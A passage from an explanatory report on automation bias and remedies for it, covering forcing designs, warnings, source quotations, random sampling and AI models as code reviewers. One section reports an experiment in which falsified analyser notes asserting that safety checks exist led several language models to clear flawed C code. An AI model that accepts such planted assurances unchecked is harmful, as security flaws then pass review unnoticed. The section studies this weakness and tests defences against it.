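*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews this research and concludes that forcing designs reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make separate decisions. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three such designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The task may also have been unsuitable, since nobody can tell from a file whether a patient will become violent.

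These designs can also make people reject good advice. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, as summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing designs made people less likely to accept both wrong and correct predictions. Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and deciding first changes its reviewers' decisions as follows.

| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total mistakes |
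|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the answer first | 45 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 105 |
| Deciding first | 90 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 130 |

*Invented figures.*

Over-reliance falls by a third, but the reviewers make more mistakes overall. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.25 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That may be the case for a drug dose, where questioning a correct answer takes a phone call, but not for a film recommendation.

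Deciding first takes more time and effort, and users often dislike it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses review software based on staff preference could therefore pick a version that prevents fewer errors.

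The dislike is not universal. *Check the box!* cites a hiring study in which people who saw a computer's ranking before the applications were less satisfied with their decision, and less confident in their own ability, than people who saw the ranking afterwards. The order may matter to people who consider the judgment part of their profession.

Having reviewers decide before they see the automated output does not help if the file itself is wrong, as with the averaged incomes in Robodebt. Reviewers also need a separate source to check the file against, as in the independent double check.

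### Warnings, responsibility and less condensed data

*Check the box!* (2023) tested three inexpensive measures together. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students in Austria, acted as human resources staff. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. Software had rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. In each set, two applicants lacked an essential qualification but had high ratings, and one had a low rating because the software had not recognised their degree.

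The first screen showed the ratings and a few keywords. The errors became apparent only on a second level of pages, which described each applicant's background. A third level contained the applicant's conversation with a chatbot. To measure verification, the researchers recorded time, clicks and page views at each level.

The control group received only basic instructions. The warning about errors also told participants to check all relevant information. The statement of responsibility cited data protection law and told participants that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Within each group, half saw one overall percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

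| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

*Group averages from the hiring experiment.*

The warning got people to open more pages, but the differences in correct choices were not statistically significant. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7 for the group with basic instructions. The statement about responsibility did not significantly affect checking or choices, although participants who had read it reported feeling more responsible.

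Participants who opened more of the detailed pages generally chose better, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. This may be because more careful people both open more pages and choose better. Every group averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

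The researchers recommend giving reviewers less condensed data, but their results offer little support for this. People who saw separate ratings spent longer on the first screen (for the first job, 181 seconds versus 106), but they did not open more of the underlying pages or choose better applicants. Three ratings are still results, and a reader can study them at length without returning to the application.

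### Putting the source beside the claim

Software can show reviewers the passage a claim rests on, so they don't have to search for it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Participants read a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it recommended. About 30 per cent of the entries were wrong. One group had the full articles, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to each entry, and a third had an explanation by a language model.

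People given the three paragraphs judged the entries about as accurately as people given the full article, and faster. People given the explanation were also fast, but accepted more entries and caught fewer errors. The researchers had prompted the model to justify each entry, but its explanations sometimes gave reasons the entry was wrong, and the researchers kept these in the study. Explanations that always supported the entry might therefore mislead people more.

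*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people more likely to rely on a chatbot's correct answers and less likely to rely on its wrong ones. Ding and colleagues found that even random links raised trust. Both findings can be true because trust and reliance are different measures.

When the evidence is close at hand and the task is to judge claims, most people open it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 64 per cent of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants still followed the AI's advice in 36 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 73 per cent where it was right, so some people who opened the evidence still reached the wrong answer.

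A displayed quotation can also be real but misleading. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the film's special effects and theme, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify a single fact, such as where Einstein was born, but a judgement about a whole document depends on the rest of it too.

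Software that confirms each quotation word for word would not detect a selective one, and the way software picks passages for the reviewer can add to the problem. The search program in the CSIRO study ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the answer under review. Suppose a lease summary states that the tenant may leave after six months, but a later clause in the lease imposes a fee for "early termination". That clause shares few words with the summary, so the search may rank it low. In an earlier study that Irons and colleagues cite, people who read excerpts worked faster than those who searched the full text, but missed more of the key information. For complicated answers, Irons and colleagues suggest sending the reviewer to the whole document.

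Their study did not test selective quotation directly, because its wrong entries were false statements that the articles contradicted or did not support. The film review is an illustration, not an experiment. Fok and Weld mention one possible remedy, a system that sets out the evidence for and against several options without recommending any of them. This would show reviewers the unfavourable passages, provided the system finds them.

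### Random samples traced back to the source

An organisation that cannot check every input can trace a random sample of cases back to the source. If a share e of all cases contains an error, each case drawn has a chance of 1 − e of being sound. The chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − e)^n.

If 2 per cent of cases are wrong and a reviewer traces 150 cases back to their inputs, the chance of finding at least one wrong case is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 per cent. The sample size needed depends mostly on how rare the errors are, and hardly at all on whether there are 10,000 cases or a million.

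| Share of cases with an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Work at 20 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 50 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If they catch only two thirds, about the rate for single nurses in the 2026 trial, e must be multiplied by two thirds, and the chance with 150 cases falls from 95 to 87 per cent. Reviewers who know in advance which cases are in the sample may also take more care over those, which would make the rest look better than they are.

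Sampling estimates a process's error rate but corrects few of the errors. If 200 cases in 10,000 are wrong, a sample of 150 will contain about three of them, and the other 197 will remain. Finding three errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 6 per cent. The organisation has to decide beforehand what sample result will make it stop and review every case.

A tiny sample is enough to catch a gross fault. Michigan later reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings that its program had made alone and that nobody had appealed. A random sample of three of those findings would have had a 99.7 per cent chance of including at least one that was later reversed. But to recognise the error, reviewers in 2014 would have had to demand evidence of weekly wages. If they had applied the agency's own rules to the same data, they could have read a thousand files and found nothing wrong.

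### AI models as reviewers

AI models now do much of the checking, particularly in programming. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models check what another tool reports. They asked models whether short pieces of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. The code came in 916 pairs, with versions from before and after programmers repaired a flaw. Some models also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

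The researchers falsified some of the notes, stating either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The model had the code and could test either claim by reading the relevant lines.

True notes hardly improved accuracy. False assurances reduced the share of flaws found by one model, deepseek-chat, from 75 to 64 per cent, and four of seven models tested later lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. The models often looked for the supposedly missing check, found it, and cleared the code.

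When deepseek-chat judged the code, it disputed 80 per cent of the false alarms but only 28 per cent of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each note separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but seldom checked unless asked. The medical students similarly tended to miss problems when the system gave no warning.

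Liu and Gao then tried several ways of getting models to check the assurances.

| Change | Model | Share of flaws found despite false assurances |
|---|---|---|
| Printing the lines of code that each note cited | deepseek-chat | No effect |
| Rewording assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | From 64% to 82% at first, but only from 38% to 45% on new code |
| Deciding before seeing the notes | deepseek-chat | Up about 5 points |
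| Checking each note in a separate step and listing the refuted ones | deepseek-chat | From 54% to 66% on new code |
| The same separate check | qwen-plus | From 78% to 84% on new code, not statistically significant |

Displaying provenance did not help, even though the printed line contradicted the note. The rewording looked like the best remedy at first, but on code the researchers had not used to choose it, the improvement was small enough to be chance. Deciding first did little to counter false assurances, but it was the only change that made true notes measurably useful.

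The separate check has the best support, though for only one of the two models. It is an input check because the model compares each note with the code, but it is not independent because the model is given the claim first. Listing the refuted notes worked better than silently removing them. The procedure doubles the number of requests to the model, which is a small drawback if a missed flaw would have serious consequences.

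The experiment tested only false assurances written so that a reader could refute them from the code provided. In a real program, the evidence may be in another file that the model never receives, and a separate check of the same code would then not show whether the assurance is true. When the notes were true, the share of flaws qwen-plus found was 5 points lower with the separate check, though this too could be chance.

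### The remedies compared

The table also includes experience of failure, automatic comparison of take-off weights and independent double checks.

| Remedy | Errors it can reach | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation that makes the fault visible | Answers that the reviewer can test against the case on screen | Possible for few tasks | Strong for mazes, weaker elsewhere |
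| Deciding before seeing the answer | Answers the reviewer could have got right alone | Time, user dislike, more good advice rejected | Mixed |
| Warning about errors | Errors the reviewer would recognise on looking | Almost none | More checking, but no better choices in one small experiment |
| Statement of responsibility | None shown | Almost none | No significant effect in the same experiment |
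| Less condensed data | None shown | Slightly more reading | No effect on deeper checking or choices |
| Source passage beside the claim | Claims that the passage contradicts | Building the search | Fairly good for simple facts, untested for selective quotations |
| Random sample traced to the source | Common errors that the source reveals | A full check of each sampled case | Exact arithmetic, but depends on how well reviewers detect errors |
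| Separate AI check of each claim | Claims that the material provided contradicts | Twice as many requests | One study, with a clear gain for one of two models |
| Experience of a failure | The kind of failure experienced | Training time | Several student experiments, mostly measured within hours |
| Automatic comparison of take-off weights | Weights that differ between devices | Connected equipment | Inferred from accidents |
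| Independent double check | Errors in reading or calculating | About five minutes of a second nurse's time | One randomised trial, with a gain only for experienced nurses |
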